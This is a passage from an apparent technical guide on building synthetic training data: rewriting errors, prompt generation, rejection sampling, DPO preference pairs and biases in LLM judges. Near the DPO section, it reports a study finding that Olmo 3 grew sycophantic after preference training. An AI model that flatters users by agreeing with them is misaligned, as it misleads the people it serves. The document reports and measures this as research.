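Some of the disagreement over model collapse is about how to define it. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 earlier papers, ranging from any increase in error to the complete loss of variety. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely, because developers keep their real data and continue to collect more. They expect some rare material to disappear, but don't know how much. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this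 paper isn't an independent assessment of them.

That loss would mainly affect people whose language is already scarce online. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns that generated text can more easily overwhelm the real text in a small language. A builder can reduce the risk by keeping every original page, labelling rewritten text so nobody mistakes it for a source, and not rewriting text in dialects or small languages unless a speaker checks the results.

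### Finding the errors that rewriting adds

Benchmark averages are weak evidence of whether rewritten pages are accurate. Niklaus and colleagues published FinePhrase samples based on a page about devices that measure cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute. The FAQ version's definition of cardiac output includes "cardiac stroke volume and cardiac output combined", which is circular and wrong. The FAQ names one device as suitable for children, while the tutorial version recommends two others for children's intensive care. The table version refers to a table but doesn't include one.

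Prompts can discourage some of this. One Nemotron-CC prompt tells the generator not to add or alter details. The FAQ prompt instead lets the generator infer questions a reader might have, which encourages it to answer from memory when the page has no answer.

To estimate how often errors occur, a builder can draw a few hundred rewritten documents at random, with equal numbers from each format, and have people compare them with their sources. They mark whether the source supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. This separates new errors from those already in the source, and mostly doesn't require an expert. Claims the source doesn't mention may still be true, so someone has to look those up.

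If 30 of 300 documents contain a new error, the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%. If none do, it is probably below 1%. It is worth counting wrong claims as well as documents with errors, because even a low error rate per claim can affect many documents. If 2% of claims are wrong and each FAQ contains 15 claims, about a quarter of the FAQs will contain an error.

Software can check the whole dataset for a few kinds of mistake. It can recompute every equation, flag numbers in a table or FAQ that don't appear in the source, and reject outputs that lack the requested format. It can also flag pages whose rewritten versions give different figures for the same thing. People still have to check for lost qualifications, as when "may help some patients" becomes "helps patients". They won't notice traits that a student model can pick up from harmless-looking text.

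## Generating instructions, answers and preference pairs

Post-training needs far less text than pretraining, so a builder can generate several answers to each prompt and discard most of them. Usually, one or more models answer a collection of prompts, and a verifier or judge checks the answers. The builder then keeps the best answers as examples to imitate, or pairs a better answer with a worse one. The builder also has to remove duplicates and test questions, preferably before generating answers to them.

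### Getting the prompts

In 2022 there were few public collections of requests to chatbots, so *Self-Instruct* (2022) had a model write them. GPT-3 received a few of 175 human-written seed tasks as examples and wrote new ones. Software discarded any new task worded too much like an existing one and added the rest to the pool of examples for later rounds. Stanford's Alpaca used the same pipeline with a more detailed prompt, according to *REFINE-AF* (2025). Since every new task derives from the seeds, a subject missing from them may well stay missing.

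*Magpie* (2024) needs no seeds. An instruction-tuned model reads conversations in a fixed format called a chat template. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the template has a marker that opens the user's turn, then the question, then markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Normally the model receives all of this and writes the answer. Magpie gives it only the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model predicts what usually comes next, a user's question. The builder then puts that question into the full template, and the same model answers it. The method requires control over the raw input, which a builder has with open weights but not with most hosted chat services.

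Builders can also use a judge to filter real prompts. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), gpt-oss-120B scored a collection of research questions and a collection of writing prompts, and the researchers wanted 9,000 prompts with a score of 4 or 5 from each. Of the 55,774 research questions, 17,022 qualified. Only 4,937 writing prompts did, so the team filled the other 4,063 places, nearly half the set, with prompts chosen at random from those that scored 3.

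The source of the prompts can greatly affect a student's performance. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, trained a separate 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 examples from each of 62 sources. Students trained on the best code sources scored 25 to 28 on coding tests, while the one trained on the worst scored 7. Mixing the two best code sources gave a higher overall average than mixing sixteen (41.3 against 36.4).

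Harder questions also trained better students. Guha and colleagues kept the code questions that GPT-4o-mini rated as most difficult, and the maths questions to which a model wrote the longest answers. This raised average scores by 4 to 6 points compared with random selection. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tried the length method in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, on tasks for agents that operate a computer. Keeping the tasks with the longest GPT-5 responses raised the average from 14.1 to 17.4. But keeping those with the shortest raised it to 16.0, so difficulty can't fully explain the gain.

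### Sampling several answers and checking them

Rejection sampling means generating several answers and keeping the ones that pass a check. For Olmo 3's coding data, Ettinger and colleagues had the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B write up to 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4.1 write test cases, then kept the answers that passed. For prompts with constraints such as a word limit, a small program checked each constraint.

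Sampling more answers to each question is an easy way to enlarge a dataset. Guha and colleagues compared datasets of 31,600 examples and found that sixteen answers per question worked about as well as one answer each to more questions. But Raoof and colleagues saw no clear gain when they went from 31,600 to 100,000 examples by adding attempts at the same tasks. Scores kept rising when they instead rewrote 997 questions about a cryptocurrency into more than 21,000 versions.

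A verifier can pass bad work if its tests are too loose. The coding tasks in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) had already passed a standard check that the tests fail before the reference fix and succeed after it. A model judge then wrote its own patches and ran them through the scorer. It rejected 30.0% of the tasks because their tests were too loose, and rewrote the descriptions of another 16.4%.

Besides grading answers that no program can check, a judge can look for faults that a program misses. *CRAFT* (2026) first used mechanical checks to remove code that didn't run, then outputs that were empty or lacked the requested figures. Several judges then looked for mismatches between the request, the plan and the code. Of more than 100,000 attempts, 15,100 remained.

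The share of samples kept also depends on the judge. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), a hallucination check reduced 8,039 samples from one generator to 6,046, and a 14-billion-parameter judge reduced those to 4,649. Rechecking and repairing rejected samples raised the total to 7,114. On samples from a smaller generator, the pipeline with repairs accepted 71.6% with the 14-billion-parameter judge but 59.3% with a 35-billion-parameter one.

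It is less clear that checking answers improves the student. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to maths questions and compared ways of choosing 31,600 of them. Students averaged 41.6 when trained on a random half, 40.0 when trained on answers that a GPT model had verified, and 41.9 when trained on all of the answers. For code and science too, no filter did clearly better than keeping everything. A long chain of reasoning with a wrong final answer may still contain many useful steps. Checking also removes more answers to hard questions than to easy ones, which could cancel the benefit of choosing hard questions.

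### How the funnel tilts towards easy prompts

Suppose a builder generates eight answers to each of 100,000 distinct prompts. The generator is right 90% of the time on easy prompts, 50% on medium ones and 5% on hard ones. A verifier keeps only the right answers. A judge then grades their clarity, and half of those at each difficulty level reach the threshold of 4 out of 5.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
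|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Answers generated | 320,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 | 800,000 |
| Answers that pass the verifier | 288,000 | 120,000 | 12,000 | 420,000 |
| Answers that also reach the judge's threshold | 144,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 210,000 |
| Prompts with at least one answer left | 39,700 | 27,000 | 5,500 | 72,200 |

Hard prompts make up 30% of the original prompts but account for under 3% of the remaining answers, even though more than half of all answers pass the verifier and 72% of prompts keep at least one answer. Keeping only one answer per prompt raises the hard prompts' share to about 8%. To keep four-fifths of the hard prompts, the builder would need about 64 answers to every prompt, or 1.9 million answers instead of 240,000.

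Accepted answers to hard prompts are also the least reliable. If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, it lets through 640 on the easy prompts, which is 0.2% of the accepted answers there. On the hard prompts it lets through 4,560, which is 28% of the accepted answers.

To see how filtering has skewed the set of prompts, the builder has to record how many of each prompt's eight answers passed, including for prompts that dropped out. A plot of these counts before and after filtering shows which difficulty levels have shrunk, and the same comparison works for topics. Reading a few dozen of the prompts with no accepted answers also helps, because some will be too hard for the generator but others will have a wrong reference answer or a broken test.

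Reinforcement learning often uses the opposite filter, because a prompt that the student always answers correctly teaches it nothing. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had the student answer each prompt eight times and removed those it got right more than five times.

### The strongest model is not always the best teacher

Guha and colleagues had three reasoning models answer the same questions and trained a student model on each set of answers. The table shows each student's average score across eight tests of maths, code and science.

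| Teacher | Code questions | Maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though R1 is the stronger model on average. R1 scores 9 points higher than QwQ-32B on CodeElo, a programming test, and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But among students trained on maths questions, R1's student did better at coding than QwQ-32B's (14.9 against 10.9).

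Raoof and colleagues found a larger reversal with agents. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 recorded attempts from each teacher.

| Teacher | SWE-bench (fixing software) | Terminal-Bench (command line) | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| GLM 5 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM 4.7 | 28.0 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| GLM 4.6 | 26.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

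The team picked GLM 4.7 because it ranked first when each test counted equally after adjusting for the spread of scores, but the top three teachers are too close to separate. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on these tests but the worst teacher by a wide margin, possibly because OpenAI doesn't return its models' full reasoning, so the student may be trained on commands without the reasoning behind them. A teacher's answers can also be too terse, or too different from what the student already does, for the student to imitate well. This fits Xu and colleagues' view that an example's quality depends on the model being trained.

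A benchmark ranking is therefore a poor way to choose a generator, and a small training run is affordable. Each of Raoof and colleagues' runs took 160 processor-hours, or about $320 at $2 an hour, plus the cost of generating the attempts.

### Preference pairs with and without a judge

Most builders train on preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the version the Olmo team used, each answer *y* has a value r(*y*) = (β / length of *y*) × log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)), where π(*y*) is the answer's probability under the model being trained, π₀(*y*) is its probability under the model before DPO, and β is a constant. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values, so the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one.

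*UltraFeedback* (2023) established the usual way of making preference pairs with a judge. Different models answer each prompt, and GPT-4 scores four answers side by side, which helps it apply the same standard to all of them. Tülu 3, an earlier Allen Institute project, used this approach on 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer and a lower-scoring one the rejected answer. Grading alone cost about $10,000.

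In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs without a judge. They took every chosen answer from Qwen2.5 3B and every rejected answer from Qwen2.5 1.5B, assuming that the larger model is usually better. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3's average on eleven benchmarks, although the 3B model was no stronger than the student. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original compute.

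A toy experiment by the same team shows why this works and how it can go wrong. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4. Using DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the number to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the paired answers, toward more headings, and went far beyond the number in either.

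Ettinger and colleagues compared both kinds of pair for the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, again with a 7-billion-parameter student.

| Preference data | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Judged pairs from the previous Olmo | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer answering models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
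| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 |

Upgrading the judge and the answering models didn't help, probably because nearly all the answers were now good, so the pairs had little contrast. Deliberately adding bad answers helped. Combining both kinds of pair worked best, but about two-thirds of its advantage over the unjudged pairs came from one reasoning test, BigBench-Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

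Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results without a judge. They kept the prompts of an older Olmo dataset but replaced its answers with those from one pair of models at a time. The original judged data raised a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model's average score by 4.80 points. The single-pair datasets, including one that preferred Qwen3 32B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's, lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

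They attribute this to style. If the strong model uses some feature in a share *p* of its answers and the weak model uses it in a share *q*, a classifier based only on that feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy ½ + ½|*p* − *q*|. For example, if 80% of the strong model's answers have headings and 30% of the weak model's do, headings alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap stays the same. When answers come from many models, the model that uses headings more often isn't always the one whose answer is chosen, so the gaps partly cancel. Curci and colleagues found that adding generators recovered part of the loss for most students, even without a judge.

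It isn't clear why the same kind of pair helped Olmo 3 and failed here. The students and tests differed, and Ettinger and colleagues also tuned the amount of data and limited how much the student could learn from length alone. The chosen answer was often much longer in both their judged and their unjudged pairs, so for chat they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered some scores after DPO but gave a better model after reinforcement learning.

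Preference pairs can also teach habits that benchmark averages don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO. Training on the judged pairs alone led to a lower rate of sycophantic agreement than training on the unjudged pairs alone. A builder who wants to avoid the cost of a judge should at least use several pairs of models and test for such changes in behavior.

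### How Olmo 3 combined the steps

For the Olmo 3 models that reason at length, Ettinger and colleagues used open-weight models for all the answers and a closed model for the code tests.

| Data | Model that wrote the answers | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | QwQ-32B | Complete reasoning |
| Code | QwQ-32B | Tests written by GPT-4.1 |
| Instructions with constraints | QwQ-32B | A program for each constraint |
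| Chat and safety | DeepSeek R1 | Topic and wording filters |
| Chosen answers in pairs | Qwen3 32B | Topic and wording filters |
| Rejected answers in pairs | Qwen3 0.6B | None |

Guha and colleagues started with about 3 million maths questions and reduced them to roughly 53,000 through filtering, deduplication and random sampling. With 16 answers to each question, they had 850,000 examples. The Olmo team regenerated answers whose reasoning was cut off, discarded those that were still incomplete, and ended up with 753,000 examples.

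The full set for imitation had 2.27 million examples. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, the team removed another 14,552, mainly answers in which the model gave another model's name and requests it couldn't fulfil. Almost half of these came from WildChat. The team also filtered out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. NVIDIA had a similar problem with some teacher models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes removing reasoning with phrases such as "our nation" from a set of more than 18 million examples. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA also published the model that graded answers during reinforcement learning, so outsiders can inspect it as well as the data.

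The preference data had 200,000 pairs and the reinforcement learning data about 105,000 prompts. Across ten tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 after imitation. Adding DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding reinforcement learning instead raised it to 71.9, and adding both raised it to 74.1. These figures come from single evaluation runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

### Removing duplicates and test questions

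Exact and near-exact matching finds repeated prompts but misses those that ask for much the same thing in different words. The Olmo team found that 1,284 of 57,819 chat prompts mentioned Natsuki, a fictional character popular in role-play. They kept at most ten prompts per character.

They split each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and removed any training example that contained at least half of those runs. They ignored stock phrases and, in maths, runs made up mostly of single characters, since many unrelated equations share these. This method can still miss a reworded test question.

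To check whether test questions had leaked into the base model's training data, the team also gave the model random rewards during reinforcement learning. In earlier research, random rewards had improved models that had already seen the test questions, apparently by bringing out memorised answers. Olmo's scores stayed flat or fell, which suggests that its base model hadn't memorised those tests. This doesn't rule out test questions in the instructions and answers that the team added later.

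## Setting up a judge and removing its presentation biases

A judge can give the same answer different grades depending on how the prompt asks for them and how the answer is presented. A builder therefore has to choose the prompt format carefully, then test whether factors such as order and length change the grades.

### One answer or two, and whether to show a reference

A judge can score one answer at a time or compare two. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that comparisons are often less noisy and match human preferences better. Comparisons suit preference pairs, which only need a winner, but a filter needs scores because the better of two answers may still be too poor to keep.

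Comparing answers also takes more calls to the judge than scoring them. For eight answers to a prompt, scoring takes eight calls, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge gets each pair in both orders.

The prompt can include a reference answer, which is a known good answer to the same question. This helps most when the grade depends on a fact the judge may not know. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports weak agreement between models and people on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and notes that such answers are hard to score without a reference. But a mistake in the reference affects every grade that depends on it, and a judge may mark down a good answer for taking a different approach from the reference. References therefore suit problems with definite answers, such as quadratic equations, better than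 open-ended tasks, such as writing short stories.

### A single score or a rubric

A judge can give one overall score or a separate verdict on each criterion in a rubric. Separate verdicts show why an answer failed and which criteria the judge can apply consistently. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models each score the same summaries three times. Two of them gave similar scores each time for coherence and factual consistency, but not for fluency.

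Asking a judge about each criterion separately doesn't reliably reduce bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight models that return probabilities instead of text in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They asked each model for one verdict based on six criteria, then for a separate verdict on each criterion, and averaged those six. With separate verdicts, the average bias across their tests fell from 11.8 to 7.7 points for one model, Clef, but rose from 11.7 to 15.1 for another, Tev1.

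### Which scale

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the models' average scores with the students' using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and falls if the models rank items differently or grade more generously.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
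| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chat answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but 0–10 did best on chat answers, which are closest to what builders grade in post-training. The study had only 25 items of each kind, so the chat result could be chance. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study compares ranges rather than numbers of steps. The choice of model mattered more than the scale. On 0–5, agreement was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B.

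A 0–5 scale is a reasonable starting point, as long as the builder keeps to it. When Li and colleagues converted each model's scores for chat answers to a common range, average agreement between the three scales was only 0.74. A cutoff of 4 out of 5 therefore won't keep the same answers as a cutoff of 8 out of 10.

### Reasoning first

Any reasoning has to come before the grade, because the judge writes one token at a time and can't change a grade it has already written.

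The evidence that reasoning helps is mixed. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests on summaries, asking for step-by-step reasoning improved neither the judges' consistency nor their agreement with people, but two of the three judges were already reasoning models. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that irrelevant cues swayed reasoning models less, but those models were also generally stronger. Reasoning also raises the price of a verdict. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, explanations took 90 to 540 tokens each and accounted for most of that price.

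### Judges that contradict themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each judge three times with the same prompt and settings. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. In one task, the judge had to say whether a summary contradicted its source, and in the other it had to choose between two chatbot conversations. The accuracy figures are for the summary task, where guessing scores 50.

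| Judge | Self-agreement, summaries | Self-agreement, chats | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the chats. A builder who grades each pair once would get a noticeably different dataset if they repeated the grading.

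Turning off sampling makes the judge choose its most probable next token every time. This hides contradictions between runs but doesn't change the underlying probabilities. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling lowers accuracy, but the drops are no larger than the normal variation between runs. Taking the majority of three runs gained 1.2 to 2.5 points but took three times the compute.

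Newer judges are more consistent. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same chat questions twice, the five text-writing judges from 2026 repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts.

### The weighted average

As described earlier, a builder with the model's weights can average the possible grades instead of using the printed one. The formula is

score = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*) / Σ *p*(*k*)

Here *k* runs over the allowed grades and *p*(*k*) is the probability that the judge prints *k*. The division is necessary because some probability goes to tokens that aren't grades.

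Suppose a judge puts 10% of its probability on 3, 50% on 4 and 30% on 5, with the other 10% on tokens such as "Score". The weighted average is (0.3 + 2.0 + 1.5) / 0.9 = 4.22, where 0.9 is the total probability on the grades. Without dividing by 0.9, the result would be 3.8, which is below 4 even though the judge gives 5 more probability than 3.

A builder who can't see the probabilities can approximate this by sampling many grades and averaging them. *G-Eval* (2023) sampled GPT-4 twenty times per item. Sampling also helps when the judge reasons before grading, because the grade probabilities depend on the reasoning it happens to write.

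### Order

A builder can test a judge for order bias by swapping the two answers and counting how many verdicts change. The July 2026 audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang) applied this test to LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that includes many in which the worse answer looks more attractive. Swapping changed 32% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% of those from four MiniMax models. The highest rate among the four was from M2.7, the newest.

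Some of those verdicts might have changed without a swap, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share that changes when they send the same prompt again. After this subtraction, swapping the order changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, but no more than 6% for any of the five newer text-writing judges.

There is no standard correction, because judges favour different positions. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the second answer and GPT-5.1 the first. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders, accept a winner only if it wins both times, and treat everything else as a tie. At MiniMax's flip rates, that would remove 12,000 to 15,000 of every 100,000 preference pairs, presumably mostly close calls. Shuffling the order at random requires no extra judging and keeps averages fair, but it leaves individual mistakes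 in the data.

### Length

Yang and colleagues tested for length bias by adding a fixed string of harmless filler to answers. Qwen3-1.7B chose the padded answer 55% of the time, compared with about 13% for the MiniMax models. Guessing may explain part of the 55%, because Qwen3-1.7B was right on only 46% of the LLMBar pairs, which is below chance.

A June 2026 study of 21 judges found almost no average length effect. Both this and the audit's finding can be true, because they measure different things. The audit added filler with no content, so it measured how a judge reacts to extra words alone. An average length effect measures whether longer answers tend to get higher grades than they deserve. That average may be near zero if a judge rewards longer answers that explain more and penalizes those that ramble.

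Judges seem to treat elaboration and filler differently. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer in all of Xu and colleagues' pairs with equal content, but it penalised obvious filler. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the text-writing judges from 2026 penalised it. All five showed a bias when the padding was on the better answer. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias, because penalising padding then makes the judge look more accurate.

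Telling the judge to ignore length isn't enough, since Lukassen and colleagues' prompt did so and the bias remained. For preference data, a builder can keep only pairs whose answers are similar in length, as the Olmo team did by limiting the difference to 100 tokens. A builder can instead estimate the effect of length and subtract it, but this is riskier.

### Formatting and tone

The formatting test shows a judge the same content with and without headings, bullet points and bold text. In Xu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini chose the formatted version every time. Zhou and colleagues gave the worse answer attractive formatting and made the better one plainer, which turned 12% of Kimi K2's correct verdicts and 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's into wrong ones. Unless formatting is part of what the builder wants to grade, the simplest remedy is to convert both answers to plain text before judging.

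Bias from tone is harder to remove. Lukassen and colleagues tested models on answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer was rewritten this way, the accuracy of a typical model that returns probabilities fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, in which case part of the drop is justified.

### Cited authority

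Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested judges on answers to questions that require combining facts from several documents. They paired each answer with a copy that had the same content plus source titles, sentence numbers and similar signs of evidence. A judge should call each pair a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the cited copy 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Adding the same amount of text without source labels had much less effect.

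Lukassen and colleagues found the opposite effect. Adding a citation to the worse answer raised the typical accuracy of their probability models from 66% to 81%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. Their citations were invented, and some were implausible, so lower grades for the cited answers may have been reasonable. A judge can apparently grade an answer higher for citations that look genuine and lower for ones that look fake, without checking whether they are real.

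A builder who cares only about the answer can remove citations before grading, or tell the judge to ignore them. If citations matter, someone has to check that the sources exist and support the claims.

### Labels saying who wrote an answer

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how authorship labels affect grades, using material with no writing style to recognise. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then graded the sets out of 7. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on average than the same sets labelled as another language model's. The true source of a set made no measurable difference. Most judges raised their grades for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's.

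In a repeat of the test on research proposals, scored out of 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1, so it doesn't make a judge uniformly more generous. Label effects are distinct from self-preference, which can appear without any label.

Labels naming real models affected the judgments of three of the eight probability models in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, but none of the newer text-writing judges. The remedy is to leave authorship out of the prompt and remove sentences such as "As Qwen, I ...". This matters especially when a model revises its own drafts, because the conversation then reveals which text it wrote.

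### When correcting for length makes rankings worse

Suppose a judge scores long answers one point higher than short ones. If people also rate the long answers one point higher, subtracting that point from the judge's scores erases a real difference in quality. The judge's scores alone can't show whether the extra point is bias.

Xu and colleagues prove this for the usual statistical correction, which models the chance that the judge prefers answer *a*, shown first, to answer *b* as

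σ(*q*ₐ − *q*ᵦ + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ) + *k*)

Here *q* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, *c* is the judge's preference for length, and *k* is its preference for the first position. Adding 1 to the quality of every long answer and subtracting 1 from *c* leaves every prediction the same. The verdicts therefore fit equally well whether long answers are better or the judge prefers length, and collecting 26 times as many didn't help. The software reports an estimate of *c* only because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated.

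The correction works well when the assumption is true. Xu and colleagues built test answers whose length was unrelated to their quality, and measured what share of the five best answers each judge's ranking identified. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correction raised that share from 50% to 82%. Stronger judges mostly identified all five without it.

On real summaries, where people rated longer ones higher, the length correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. On a set of chat answers ranked by GPT-4, it lowered the share of the best answers found from 58% to 52%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

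A small set of trusted comparisons can show whether to use the correction. Xu and colleagues applied it only if the corrected ranking agreed with those comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking did. With at least 10 comparisons, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, though these reused only 60 sets of answers. But with 40 comparisons, it allowed a useful correction only 59% of the time.

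Another way is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. Since the two versions are equal in quality, the judge's preference for length can be measured. This requires generating extra text, and someone has to check that the longer version adds no content.

### When forcing ties hides real differences

Strict instructions can also remove information from a judge's grades. Zhao and colleagues wrote increasingly strict prompts telling judges to ignore citations. The strictest required a tie unless the answers clearly differed in substance, and it stopped judges from choosing a worse answer because of its citations. Accuracy on plainly wrong answers stayed at 93% or above. A builder who checked only those two results would have missed the lost information and adopted the prompt.

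The damage appeared in a test of 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but one left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time, even though the incomplete one had the citations. With the strictest prompt, it chose the complete answer 2% of the time and otherwise almost always called a tie. With a less extreme prompt that put correctness first, the rate of choosing the complete answer fell to 71.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% for DeepSeek V4-Flash.

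Citations had misled GPT-5.5 mainly on pairs that people considered equal, which mattered least. The strictest prompt fixed those errors but made the judge nearly useless on the more important pairs.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by splitting the work into two calls. The judge first rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, without source labels, and then compares the records. With this method, the same three judges reached 97% to 100%, and the smaller Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 12B reached 96.5% to 98.5%. It cost five to six times as much as a single call. Much of the grading probably happens in the first call, since that is where the judge notes missing support. A cheaper precaution is to include some pairs with a known moderate difference in every bias test, and reject any prompt that makes the judge call them ties.

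### Fine-tuned judges

Most of the judges discussed so far are general models with a prompt, but some models, such as JudgeLM and Prometheus, are trained specifically to judge. The table shows how often a cue turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

| Judge | Length | Authority | Formatting | Order | All 12 cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 3% | 22% | 10% | 10% |
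| DeepSeek R1 | 23% | 11% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 6% | 12% | 25% | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 13% | 22% | 46% | 22% |
| Selene Mini 8B (fine-tuned) | 24% | 22% | 48% | 15% | 24% |
| JudgeLM 7B (fine-tuned) | 59% | 29% | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Auto-J 13B (fine-tuned) | 74% | 42% | 62% | 16% | 39% |
| Prometheus 7B v2 (fine-tuned) | 51% | 63% | 53% | 31% | 42% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial cues. But the fine-tuned judges are also much smaller than the best prompted ones, and three of the four are based on older models. Fine-tuning seems to have helped Selene, which scored 24%, compared with 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was fine-tuned from. JudgeLM was right on only 53% of the unaltered pairs, so its other figures are hard to interpret.

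Training against specific cues had a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on pairs that included extra bad answers with cues such as length, good formatting or many citations. Its rate fell from 27% to 11%, compared with 21% after the same training without those answers. However, the trained judge was then right more often on the altered pairs (77%) than on the originals (72%). It may have learned to mark down the cues instead of ignoring them, since they nearly always appeared on the worse answer. If so, it would also mark down good answers that are long or well formatted, so anyone training a judge this way should put the cues on good answers too.

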